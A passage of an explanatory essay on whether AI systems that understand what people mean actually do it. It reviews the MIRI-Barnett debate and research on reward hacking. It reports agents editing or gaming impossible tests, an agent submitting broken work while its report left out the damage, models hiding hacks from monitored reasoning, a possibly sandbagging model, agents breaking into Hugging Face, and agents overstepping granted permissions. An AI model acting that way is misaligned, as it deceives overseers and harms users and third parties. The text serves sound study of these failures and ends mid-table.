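When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, all three preferred Pia's instructions but answered that Lisa left out more, although both speakers left out the same amount. The models had detected that Lisa was harder to follow but gave the wrong reason. In a second experiment, the models could pay to ask a question, and which speaker they were dealing with hardly affected when they did so.

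Models drop an inference more readily when the speaker openly takes it back. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested this with short exchanges. In one, Aya hints that a friend needs someone to buy drinks, then adds that he must have got around to it by now. In the telephone conversations, the best model became less confident of the implied statement after 84% of such remarks, and people did so after 92%. Lisa never takes anything back, so a builder has to learn about her from its own failures.

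People often adjust to a speaker without being told to. A listener who hears "the tall" usually looks for a tall object with a shorter one of the same kind beside it, since otherwise the adjective would be unnecessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers could no longer detect this habit in listeners whose speaker used too many or too few adjectives and called things by the wrong names, even though nobody had told the listeners anything about the speaker.

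### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests give everything a reader needs in a few sentences, but real commands can depend on old files, earlier conversations and facts about other people. In Cao and colleagues' study, every model scored lower on longer dialogue than on short invented scenes. Gemini's average score on jokes, irony and broken maxims in English fell from 99% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 68% to 41%. Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier, because a model that recognises the right reading in a list might not have produced it without the list.

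The tests also mostly measure whether a model understands what a remark conveys, and rarely whether it recognizes conditions that a speaker left out of an order. The office worker who wanted her 2024 invoices deleted did not hint at the tax dispute, so a model could score 100% on indirect requests and still delete the disputed invoices.

Another limitation is that researchers usually treat the readers' most common answer as correct. Arai and Ren removed items on which readers disagreed too much, which makes the test less ambiguous but excludes the cases where a wrong guess is most likely. Hota and Jokinen kept such items, and for one message only 43% of readers chose the most common answer. A model that gave that answer would count as correct, although most readers thought the sender wanted something else. The researchers had invented the messages, so there was no sender to ask. The building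 task is better in this respect because each instruction has a target structure, and the builder is right only if the result matches it.

Interpreting a remark the way most people would mean it works worst for people with unusual habits. Lisa is a very simple example, since she does only one odd thing, in one kind of sentence. A real person might write "urgent" on everything, or "maybe" when the answer is no. Their colleagues learn this within a week or two, but these tests mostly give a model one remark from a stranger. People who write in a language that is less common in a model's training data are at a similar disadvantage. The Llama models in Cao and colleagues' study did worse in Chinese than in English, and the smallest one scored 88% on indirect requests in English but 37% in Chinese.

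Finally, the tests score each item against one answer, which works only if the speaker has something definite in mind. Someone who asks for "something nice for the living room" may not have decided between a lamp and a rug. A model can still answer her, and will probably suggest what most people who make that request would like.

MacLisp users complained that DWIM suited only its creator, Teitelman. A language model learns from a great many people instead of one, but the complaint still holds for anyone who differs from most of them. It is also harder to make when users don't yet know what they want. A programmer whose typing DWIM miscorrected knew what the line should have said and could undo the change, but someone who has not made up her mind has nothing to check the model's guess against and may simply end up with whatever it guessed.

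## Does a machine that understands what was meant therefore do it?

A language model that chooses the right reading in a test has shown that it can tell what a speaker wants. Whether it will then do what the speaker wants is a separate question, which people were debating years before any machine could pass such a test. The first round of the debate, around 2013, was about hypothetical machines. The second began in 2023, when GPT-4 was already doing what people meant most of the time.

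Both sides say a machine "cares" about something if it chooses actions by how well they bring that thing about. The word doesn't imply that the machine feels anything.

### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought that stories like Bostrom's frozen smiles described a machine that could not exist. In his example, people tell an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. He argued that a machine that confused this with what people meant would also get most other subtle things wrong, so it would never have become powerful. It might, for example, destroy itself by running a million amps through its own circuits.

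Loosemore later wrote that readers had missed his main point, which was about consistency. His opponents imagined an AI that could outwit the whole human race when people tried to switch it off, and yet thought it was making people happy while everyone on the planet told it to stop. They had not explained why its foolishness would stay confined to one subject. His argument comes down to this:

1. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to understand many subtle things, including how people might try to stop it.
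2. It is no harder to understand that people don't want the drip.
3. So a dangerous machine would know that the drip is not what anyone meant.
4. A machine that knows this will not go ahead, because going ahead would be a gross failure of reasoning, and a machine that reasons so badly would fail elsewhere too.
5. So a dangerous machine would not put people on the drip.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied in a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, probably better than they did. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

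1. A machine chooses actions that serve its goals, and uses its beliefs to predict which actions those are.
2. It gets its first goals from programmers, before it is very clever and while they still have an imperfect grasp of what they want.
3. Its goals will therefore probably differ from what the programmers meant.
4. As it becomes cleverer, it learns what they meant. This improves its beliefs, but it changes what the machine pursues only if its goals already refer to what the programmers meant.
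5. So it can know what they meant and do something else.

Bensinger disputes Loosemore's fourth premise. Loosemore saw a contradiction in a machine that is trying to make people happy and knows that the drip makes them miserable. According to Bensinger, the machine was trying to increase whatever its programmers wrote down when they had happiness in mind, such as the amount of dopamine in human brains, rather than happiness itself. The drip does that very well, so the machine could agree with everything the protesters said and still continue.

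MIRI's 2017 research agenda draws an analogy with human evolution. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to reproduction, and this has not turned them against contraceptives. The analogy shows that an intelligent creature can understand the "purpose" of the process that shaped it without adopting that purpose. It is a poorer guide to how often this will happen in machines, since people evolved without being told of this "purpose" or rewarded for respecting it.

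Much depends on the form the goal takes. If programmers write a formula for happiness, the machine can learn everything about happiness without the formula changing. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had this case in mind when he wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as its makers programmed it, and that the program may be a poor match for what they intended. But if the goal is the word "happiness", and the machine applies its best understanding of the word whenever it acts, then better understanding should produce better behaviour. Loosemore's objection is much stronger against this second kind of machine, though nobody knew how to build one in 2013.

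His second premise is also open to doubt. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), a reply to a later paper by Loosemore, Kaj Sotala defended only the modest claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. An otherwise intelligent machine might therefore go wrong about values in particular. Sotala had previously argued for a stronger claim, as MIRI had, but was no longer sure it was justified.

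### Making "do what I mean" the goal

If a machine knows what people mean but pursues something else, an obvious remedy is to make that knowledge guide its actions. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on wishes suggested programming the AI to make paperclips "in the way that I mean". (Making paperclips is the standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that a superintelligence might take too far.)

Bensinger objected that programmers would have to install the goal in an early version of the machine, which might not understand the sentence "start understanding what I mean". He added that meaning might turn out to be thousands of separate problems with no common solution, and that working out what people mean might first require a good understanding of their values. In that case, teaching the machine to understand what people mean would be no easier than programming the values directly.

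He also thought the "do" in "do what I mean" left dangerous room for error, because a good response to a request depends on the speaker's unstated goals, and the machine might give them too little weight. Finally, programmers could not ask the finished superintelligence how to write the code it would develop from.

Bensinger granted that code that made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would solve the problem. He accepted "do what I mean" as a goal, but thought that giving an AI that goal was the original problem restated.

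His objections about language are much less convincing now. Developers didn't need a theory of meaning, because language models learned enough about meaning from text for Ouyang and colleagues to train one to act on that knowledge. The objection about timing is also weaker now. Developers still can't consult a superintelligence, but they can give a current model a list of principles in plain English and have it write training examples for the next model.

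While discussing the wishes essay with Yudkowsky, one commenter said the old problem had looked like a trap because a machine must understand human values before it can care about them, and a machine clever enough to understand them would already be deadly if it didn't care. But models that were not deadly came to understand human values first, the commenter said, so developers can aim their training at that understanding. The commenter added that a model might hit that target by caring, by deceiving its trainers, or by a kind of detachment that is neither. This leaves Bensinger's objection about the "do" unresolved.

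### How much a willing machine needs to understand

Yudkowsky later treated "do what I mean" as a matter of degree. He set out six levels in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. The table applies them to an AI asked to cure a patient's cancer.

| Level | What the AI takes into account | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Only the task | May propose a cure that kills the patient, so people have to check every side effect |
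| Do what you don't know I dislike | Things people generally value, such as health | Plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts, so its plans need fewer corrections |
| Do what you know I understood | What people believe will happen | Tells them when it expects something different |
| Do what I know I mean | A psychological model of what people want | Works out that they want the patient to be healthier |
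| Do what I don't know I mean | What they might want if they knew more | Warns them of a fact that could change their minds |
| Extrapolated volition | What they would want if they were as clever as the AI | Does what they would then have told it to do |

If the office worker assumed the disputed invoices would stay, an assistant at the fourth level would keep them. If she wanted to delete them because she wrongly believed the dispute was over, an assistant would have to be at the fifth level to notice her mistake. Even then, Yudkowsky thought the assistant should normally warn her rather than act on its prediction of what she would decide. At the sixth level, the assistant acts on that prediction and is no longer following her order in any ordinary sense.

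An AI at the lowest level can still be safe if people vet each plan. This view is milder than Yudkowsky's 2007 claim that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. He also thought the higher levels carried risks. A detailed model of human psychology would help a machine deceive its programmers if something else went wrong. A preference for doing what people mean is complicated and could break in training, though he thought this less likely if a separate process produced the plans and the machine used its model of people only to flag bad ones.

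Yudkowsky also worried that people would stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Teitelman's users had already gone for coffee while DWIM corrected their programs. People might stop checking when the machine is right 99% of the time instead of 99.999999%. An assistant that carries out a thousand commands a day would make ten mistakes a day at the first rate and one in about 270 years at the second.

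The hierarchy describes how much an already aligned AI needs to understand, but it doesn't explain how to make an AI willing to do what was meant.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

By 2023, many people were saying that language models had proved MIRI wrong. MIRI usually answered that it had never doubted that an AI would understand people, only that it would care. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted this answer and argued that MIRI should change its mind anyway.

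Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, distinguished understanding human values from having an explicit function that scores how good or bad an outcome is, which is more useful. A machine that understands human values might lie about them or keep quiet. The function's scores are visible, so programmers could in principle connect it to a machine that maximises whatever it scores highly. He argued that MIRI's writers had thought it would be hard to obtain such a function and, separately, hard to make a machine care about it.

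Barnett thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and its judgements of whether an outcome was good or bad were close to an average person's. It understood what users intended and also did it. He claimed that one of two hard problems had turned out easier than expected, and that this should make people more hopeful. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was solved.

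He looked for evidence of MIRI's earlier views in its older talks and papers. In a 2017 talk, Soares retold the sorcerer's apprentice story from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey had left many other things he cared about out of the broom's objective. Soares had also written that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

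Barnett's best evidence is probably an Arbital passage about a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the passage, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", since a superintelligence could supply the description. GPT-4 is far from such a function, but Barnett thought it unreasonable to require more than ordinary human judgement. In 2007 Yudkowsky had described the missing information as the judgements that "you would make", and an ordinary person already has that information.

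### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step. He wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's preferences, which was the difficult part. Getting it into the machine's predictions, he argued, would help only as much as smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

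Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting machines to be ignorant, and that his post had said so. He was right, and Yudkowsky's first reply mostly addresses a claim Barnett had disowned. But Yudkowsky also answers the claim Barnett did make, by saying that if the hard part is making a machine care, a function nobody knows how to make it care about is not much progress.

One of Barnett's critics compared the function to a telephone. A short program can dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem. Another participant in the discussion of Barnett's post objected that a person on the telephone is slower than a superintelligence and lacks the context for its decisions. A language model's knowledge of values can be part of the same system that makes the decision. This is an advantage over the telephone,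 but there must still be some way to make the system act on that knowledge.

Soares doubted that GPT-4's judgements were in the right form for a superintelligence to maximise. A function can match people's judgements of ordinary outcomes and be badly wrong about outcomes nobody has thought of, and a powerful machine would search for those outcomes if they scored highest. Ouyang and colleagues had a small version of this problem with their reward model, and penalised the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

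When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like alignment researchers' indirect proposals, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that the experiment would only tangentially test the ability he had in mind.

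Bensinger argued that caring should be harder to produce than understanding, because reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. A machine that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the habits of reasoning that fix this will also help with economics and human psychology. But a machine can be excellent at astrophysics without valuing human welfare.

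Another participant replied that training also penalizes bad behavior, because developers decide what to reward. If half of a model's training examples concern how to behave, training penalizes it as much for behaving badly as for getting facts wrong. The feedback also becomes more precise as the model improves, so a model that has learned never to lie will next be penalized for refusing to lie to Nazis.

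In response, Bensinger imagined developers who want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. The AI accidentally acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi instead, and believes that making diamonds will let it calculate more. In training, it makes diamonds as diligently as an AI that wants them, so training does not penalize its goal. His critic was not persuaded, arguing that developers control the whole of training and that a model acquires only the tendencies they reinforce.

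They were arguing about different evidence. InstructGPT showed that training shapes what models do in situations like those it covers. Bensinger's example concerns two machines that behave identically in training and differ afterwards, so good behaviour in training can't distinguish them. His example doesn't establish that training will often produce the insincere one.

A third participant thought that as a model's picture of the world improves, any goal becomes easier to specify in terms of it, including wrong ones. On this view, the fact that human values have become easier to specify is encouraging only if they have become easier relative to the other goals that training might produce.

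Yudkowsky and Soares still think language models have not removed the difficulty. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, on the website for their 2025 book, they grant that human-like concepts might play some part in what drives an AI. But they argue that most ways of giving an AI some preference people share would still end badly, because caring in exactly the right way is "a narrow target".

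### What the older writers had predicted

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called this claim obviously false and pointed out that the essay's main example, the Outcome Pump, is not an AI. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, which matters because a superintelligence would have to want what that information describes.

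Later that year Yudkowsky suggested that the necessary information might come to tens of thousands of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in, which is less data than a page of plain text, and thought that anything between a hundred and a billion bits would pose about the same problem. He added that the 2007 essay left open the possibility that getting the bits into the machine's preferences was as easy as having people type in the answers. He thought it was hard, but had argued for that elsewhere.

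A review of Barnett's post disputes the note's denial that the essay is a parable about AI, and the objection has some basis. The essay opens by sorting genies by whether anyone can safely give them a wish, and it discusses what cleverer genies might do. It was natural to apply the essay to AI, and Muehlhauser and Helm had imagined a similar genie for that purpose.

Still, the note is right on its main point. Nobody has produced a passage in which Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligence would misunderstand people. In 2001 he wrote that a friendly AI should respond to its programmers' intentions, and Bensinger's 2013 title begins "The genie knows". People who say that language models disproved MIRI's prediction by understanding what people mean are wrong about what MIRI predicted.

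MIRI's writers did misjudge how early AI would understand language. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If AI had gained both abilities at almost the same time, developers would have had little chance to use its understanding of language to prepare for AI that could control Earth's destiny.

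It is harder to say whether MIRI thought a usable statement of human values would be difficult to obtain. Bensinger denied that MIRI had ever considered this an important part of the problem. He said the cauldron story was about how unnatural small tasks are for a machine that maximises. A machine maximising the probability that the cauldron is full always has a reason to add more water. But Soares also blamed what Mickey had left out of the function, and the Arbital passage is difficult to explain if the function was unimportant. Barnett seems to be right that MIRI presented obtaining such a statement as a serious difficulty, though always alongside the difficulty of making a machine care.

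The evidence now favours Barnett on the difficulty of stating human values, at least to the standard of an ordinary person's judgement about ordinary outcomes. It also counts against the expectation that a general AI system would follow instructions to absurd extremes. It is much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable machine would care about those values. Barnett agrees that alignment might become very difficult above some level of intelligence, so his disagreement with MIRI is partly about how encouraging systems below that level are.

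### Knowing what was meant and doing something else

People often understand a command and still don't do what was meant. A child who hears "put the tablet down" may lay it on the table and keep watching. Bridgers and colleagues treat this as intentional misunderstanding, since the child has to know what the parent meant in order to find a reading that technically complies.

Early language models were not very good at finding loopholes. Murthy and colleagues asked several models to rate loopholes and to invent their own. Many rated using a loophole as less trouble than refusing outright, as people do, but only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could invent loopholes.

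In the later experiment, a user asks for "some" of the objects a model is trying to keep. Commercial models and the stronger open ones could find the ambiguity and exploit it. The models that did so reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and about the conflict between their goal and the user's, which is good evidence that they were not simply misreading the request. But the researchers had given the models the conflicting goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted.

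Models can also fail to act on what they know without any such goal. In 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen reported asking ChatGPT almost every week for a poem that didn't rhyme, and nearly always getting one that did. In a separate conversation, it could identify which words rhymed. An older, much weaker model that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza from a prompt that made GPT-4 rhyme. Nobody at OpenAI can have wanted this, and the most likely explanation is that training from human ratings had given the model a habit of rhyming strong enough to override a simple instruction.

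An ethical objection could have a similar effect. If a developer asks a model for help with work that its training has led it to treat as wrong, the model could refuse openly, or it could do the work poorly without saying so.

The developer might attribute the poor work to a lack of ability. To check this, they could give the model pairs of equally hard tasks that differ only in stated purpose and compare the results.

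Such a model would do less than what was required under any reading of the request, whereas a literal genie carries out the words to excess.

In each of these cases, the user's request competes with a goal the experimenters supplied, a habit from training or an ethical objection. In reward hacking, it competes with a tendency, learned in training, to pursue a high score over the purpose of the task.

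### Why they usually go together

In ordinary use there is often no such competitor, and a model that understands a request usually carries it out. When GPT-5.1 filled the gaps in Pragmatic Pia's building instructions, it nearly always built the structure she had in mind, rather than just choosing the right interpretation from a list. InstructGPT likewise acted on requests that GPT-3 usually didn't answer, though GPT-3 could probably often have interpreted them.

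One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post offered a plausible explanation for this. They argued that predicting what people want and providing it are almost the same thing in a system like GPT-4, because it works by producing the text it predicts people would want. Children may learn morality in a similar way, by predicting how others will react and letting those predictions guide what they do. If the argument is right, Yudkowsky's sharp distinction between a machine's predictions and its preferences may not fit language models well.

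Another participant agreed with MIRI about the danger but thought it misleading to deny that current models care about people's preferences. He wrote that they do, and that the problem is to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. A robust AI would have no other goals mixed in, would apply its values correctly in new situations, and would keep them when it pursued its aims much harder. He would become more hopeful if developers could, without separate filters, stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.

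Some pessimists also expected ordinary reliability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by behaving roughly as the sponsor wants, so it need not be pretending. Then it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. Barnett thought language models were better evidence than this story implies, because they already have general knowledge, including what it would mean to be shut down, and have shown little sign of seeking power.

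Barnett later asked Yudkowsky at what level of ability he expected the trouble to begin, and described two developments that might count against Yudkowsky's view. One was an AI that matched all but the most capable 1% of people at many remote jobs and at pursuing goals for months, while still letting its users switch it off and carrying out their instructions as intended. The other was an economy in which AI did much of the scientific research, shops sold strawberries copied cell by cell, and everyone was still alive.

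Either would be impressive evidence, but Barnett's first test requires only that there be no sign of "blatant" misinterpretation or disobedience, so a model that quietly handed in poor work could pass it.

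## Why do capable AI agents still meet the wording of a task and miss its purpose?

A programmer who asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) to make her tests pass wants a working program, not code that works only for those tests. Either would satisfy the wording of her request, and a current model can usually tell which one she wants. Agents still sometimes write code that works only for the tests, probably because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, even when it isn't what the user meant.

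OpenAI's 2016 boat-race agent had only a score to pursue. Today's agents also receive a request, which they mostly understand, but they approach it with habits learned in training, where a grader determined what counted as success.

### How a score becomes a habit

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an honest fix passes the tests 40% of the time, because the bugs are hard, and that code written only to satisfy the tests passes 90% of the time. This second kind of code is a *hack*. At first the model writes a hack in 1% of its attempts. In each round of training it attempts many tasks, and then learns to imitate whichever attempts passed. The odds of a hack change like this:

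new odds = old odds × (90% ÷ 40%)

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that are hacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 10 | 97% |

Real training algorithms take smaller and more complicated steps in the same direction. The arithmetic is the same as the Outcome Pump's, except that the chance of passing the tests replaces the chance of surviving the reset.

The formula doesn't include how well the model understands the programmer. Understanding might still matter at the start, because if it keeps the model from ever trying a hack, training can't reinforce one. But it could also help the model write hacks that look more like real fixes.

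With these numbers, training would favour honest fixes only if the grader caught more than five in nine hacks. If the bugs were easier and honest fixes passed 95% of the time, the grader would not need to catch any. So the pressure to hack is greatest on tasks where the model usually fails, which are also the tasks developers need in order to teach it anything new.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

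On an ordinary benchmark, a hack and a good solution both count as a pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the task. They took 103 hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. In one version of each task they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but include a test that requires the function to reject 7. The agent could pass by writing a special rule for 7.

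The agents' instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the contradictory ones. Agents broke their instructions less often on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed answer.

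Some agents edited the tests, while others found more inventive ways to pass them. When one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created a kind of object that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. Neither solution seems likely to have come from misunderstanding the task.

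An agent that took its instructions literally would have done better here, because it would have stopped as instructed. These agents passed the tests, the sort of thing graders score, but followed neither the wording nor the purpose of their instructions.

These rates come from impossible tasks, which are unusual, and don't show how often agents cheat on possible ones. But as Zhong and colleagues note, the evaluation group METR had already found o3 cheating on its research tasks in 2025, in one case by tampering with the clock the scoring program relied on. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted one of METR's tests and several from another group. It also found that o3 hacked far more than the four other models tested, often after being told not to.

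### Seeing the purpose and finding an excuse

An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew what the user wanted. In one case from *Why do models task game*, a set of experiments mainly on the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the agent had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds. If it failed, it was to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. A script let it check the speed and whether the charts still looked the same, but the automatic check before release tested neither.

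Early on, the agent wrote that the script was meant to ensure that faster code did not change the charts, and it twice undid changes that damaged them. After more than a hundred steps, it had a legitimate version that took 224 milliseconds and another that took 143 but matched the original output only 7.7% of the time. It submitted the faster one, reasoning that the instructions "don't explicitly say the output must match". Its description of the work did not mention the damage.

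The agent understood the intended meaning long before it used the literal reading as an excuse. It acted like a child who is told to put the tablet down, sets it on the table and keeps watching.

The model cheated this way in only 2 of 77 attempts. Still, in the experiments its willingness to cheat depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn credit, so it was not just repeating a fixed trick. Some models also kept improving their code after someone had told them that no further work was needed, which no literal or generous reading of that instruction would permit.

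### Siding with the grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval can look well behaved throughout training, like Bensinger's imaginary diamond-making AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method for detecting such a model by changing what it believes about its grader.

1. Invent a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second world in which these preferences are reversed.
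2. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and papers that take each world for granted.
3. Train one copy of the model being tested on the documents from each world.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. They also had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because when they changed only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

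The agent could finish one task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers tested versions of o3 saved earlier and later in the same reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
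|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is the important figure because all the documents discussed honesty, which seems to have made the earlier version more honest regardless of what it believed about the grader.

The later version's behaviour depended much more on the grader. It was not simply more dishonest, since it nearly always kept its promise when it thought the grader wanted that. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

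In a comparison of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had learned to hack, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the hacking version's by 86.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model attend to its grader, at least in programming. They are weaker evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training. The problem persists in newer models. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

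### A penalty for mentioning it

Developers can look for hacks in a model's reasoning and penalise any they find there. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any product, when a penalty meant for hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

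The model could have avoided the penalty by giving up hacks, but it would have lost the score they earned. Leaving them out of its reasoning let it avoid the penalty and keep the score. A comparable run supports this explanation: when the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, it mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

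### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to score well on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) at first described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called reward hacking a primary cause, because the agents were trying to look up the answers instead of solving the tasks.

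Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 tasks accounted for much of the trouble, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found rising rates of elaborate cheating in a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced that cheating.

In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan compared the model to a genie, writing that it had taken literally its goal of getting the highest possible score. Nobody had told it to attack another company. The instructions were fine, so filtering out bad ones could not have prevented the attack.

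*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, published on Schneier on Security, calls for researchers to measure the gap between what a user asks for and what the AI does, which it names the *genie coefficient*. It describes two kinds of genie. One, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misses the point of a request, like an agent that buys a coffee plantation when asked for a cup of coffee. The other, the golem, does what the user wanted but disregards the harm it causes along the way, like an agent that hacks an airline to book a flight.

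The coefficient is a proposed family of benchmarks and has no formula yet. Testers would give an agent tasks containing a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also measure whether the agent got the job done, because otherwise an agent that refused everything or asked endless questions would score perfectly. They would test the same model with different surrounding software, since that software determines which tools the model can use and how freely it can act.

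### Was it a literal reading?

The genie comparison only partly fits the Hugging Face incident. Schneier and Raghavan published their essay in July, before OpenAI released excerpts from the agents' reasoning. One agent had noted that its task was to attack a particular target, "not external HF", so it understood that its instructions, taken literally, did not cover Hugging Face. It held back at first, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

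Schneier and Raghavan used "goal" to mean the score. On that view, the agents pursued an objective literally rather than reading a request literally. The comparison works better that way, but it still does not quite fit. Most of the agents already had the right answer, by cheating, and kept going because they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so they gained nothing by continuing.

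The agents acted on a belief about what the grader wanted, as Højmark's versions of o3 did. A trained drive to score well explains this better than a literal reading of the task does, although the difficulty of the tasks and the agents' influence on one another also contributed. Not every agent joined in, and some refused on ethical grounds.

The DeepSeek case is a better example of both at once. The agent was inclined to report success, and a literal reading of the instructions let it justify doing so. The genie coefficient would count both cases as failures, which is reasonable from the user's point of view. A developer would still need to know the cause, since rewording the request can remove a justification without changing the inclination to report success.

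### Doing more than anyone asked

Agents also fail by doing too much. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. According to Schneier on Security, by the time he came back it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the bug, and Willison called the model "relentlessly proactive".

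Willison hadn't asked for any of this, and whether it was overreach depends on what he would have allowed. A keen colleague might have done much the same on a test machine, and nothing suggests that the agent broke anything, but the same initiative would be less welcome on a computer running a business. Schneier and Raghavan report that the Chinese company Moonshot has warned of "excessive proactiveness" in its latest model.

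In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how often agents took actions the user hadn't authorised on harmless programming tasks, such as deleting unrelated files or changing settings the user never mentioned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took no such actions when the prompt spelled out what it could touch. When they removed only that statement, it took them 17.1% of the time. The other models they compared showed similar increases.

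So the agent respected a limit that was written down but often missed the same limit when it had to infer it. Lieber's servant faced this problem with the soup meat, and an assistant that didn't know about the office worker's tax dispute would face it too. Qu and colleagues also conclude that a benchmark stating the limits tests whether an agent can match its actions to a text, and reveals little about its judgement.

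A larger test, *SNARE* (2026), ran four agent programs with five models each, 10,000 runs in all, and found overreach on 19.51% of harmless tasks. The researchers designed their scenarios to bring out overreach, so the figure is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. They cite real incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases.

They also point out that the usual benchmarks count a task as complete even if the agent did other things along the way. A grader that did the same in training would not penalize overreach. If checking an extra file sometimes helped to fix a bug, and changing it without permission was never penalized, training would strengthen both behaviors. That could explain some of these results, but neither study tested it.

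### What reduces these failures

Clearer instructions help, sometimes a great deal. The last row of this table is the overreach result from Qu and colleagues, and the other rows come from Zhong and colleagues, who measured cheating on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
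| Stricter prompt, real software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
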